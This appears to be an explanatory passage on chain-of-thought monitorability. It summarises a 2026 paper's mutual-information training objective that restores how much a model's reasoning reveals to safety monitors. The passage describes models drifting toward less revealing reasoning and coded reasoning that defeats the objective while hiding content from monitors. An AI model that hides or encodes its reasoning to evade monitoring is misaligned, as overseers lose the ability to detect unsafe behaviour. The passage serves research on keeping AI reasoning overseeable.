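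If developers use a monitor to find and repair flawed training tasks, they will repair the flaws that models mention in their reasoning and leave the others. Over many training runs, this can indirectly favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an objective that uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict, which they measure by the mutual information

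H(output | question) − H(output | question, reasoning)

H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. If a model's output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the first term is 1 bit. If a reader can use the reasoning to predict which it will be with 90% accuracy, the second term is about 0.47 bits, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information. Because the objective never labels any output as good or bad, it doesn't reward a model for looking harmless.

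Other training had made the reasoning of three models less informative. They tested it on these models, and it improved monitorability in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models with undamaged reasoning. These results are encouraging because they suggest that developers can restore monitorability after it declines.

But the coded reasoning described earlier in this section, which nobody wants, is also a best solution of this objective, because replacing every word with another according to a fixed code doesn't change mutual information. The full paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), distinguishes three ways reasoning can fail: it lacks the relevant information, people and other models can't understand it, or the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from it. The objective directly addresses only the first. As before, the reasoning stays in English because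 the model started from human text and training has not moved it far enough away.

A developer who uses such an objective should therefore keep a separate measure of readability out of training, and stop if that measure and the objective begin to diverge. The order of training also matters. The experiments add the new objective as a separate stage, and the paper leaves open how well the gains survive further training. If developers then return to rewarding only final answers, that reward does nothing to keep the restored reasoning readable.
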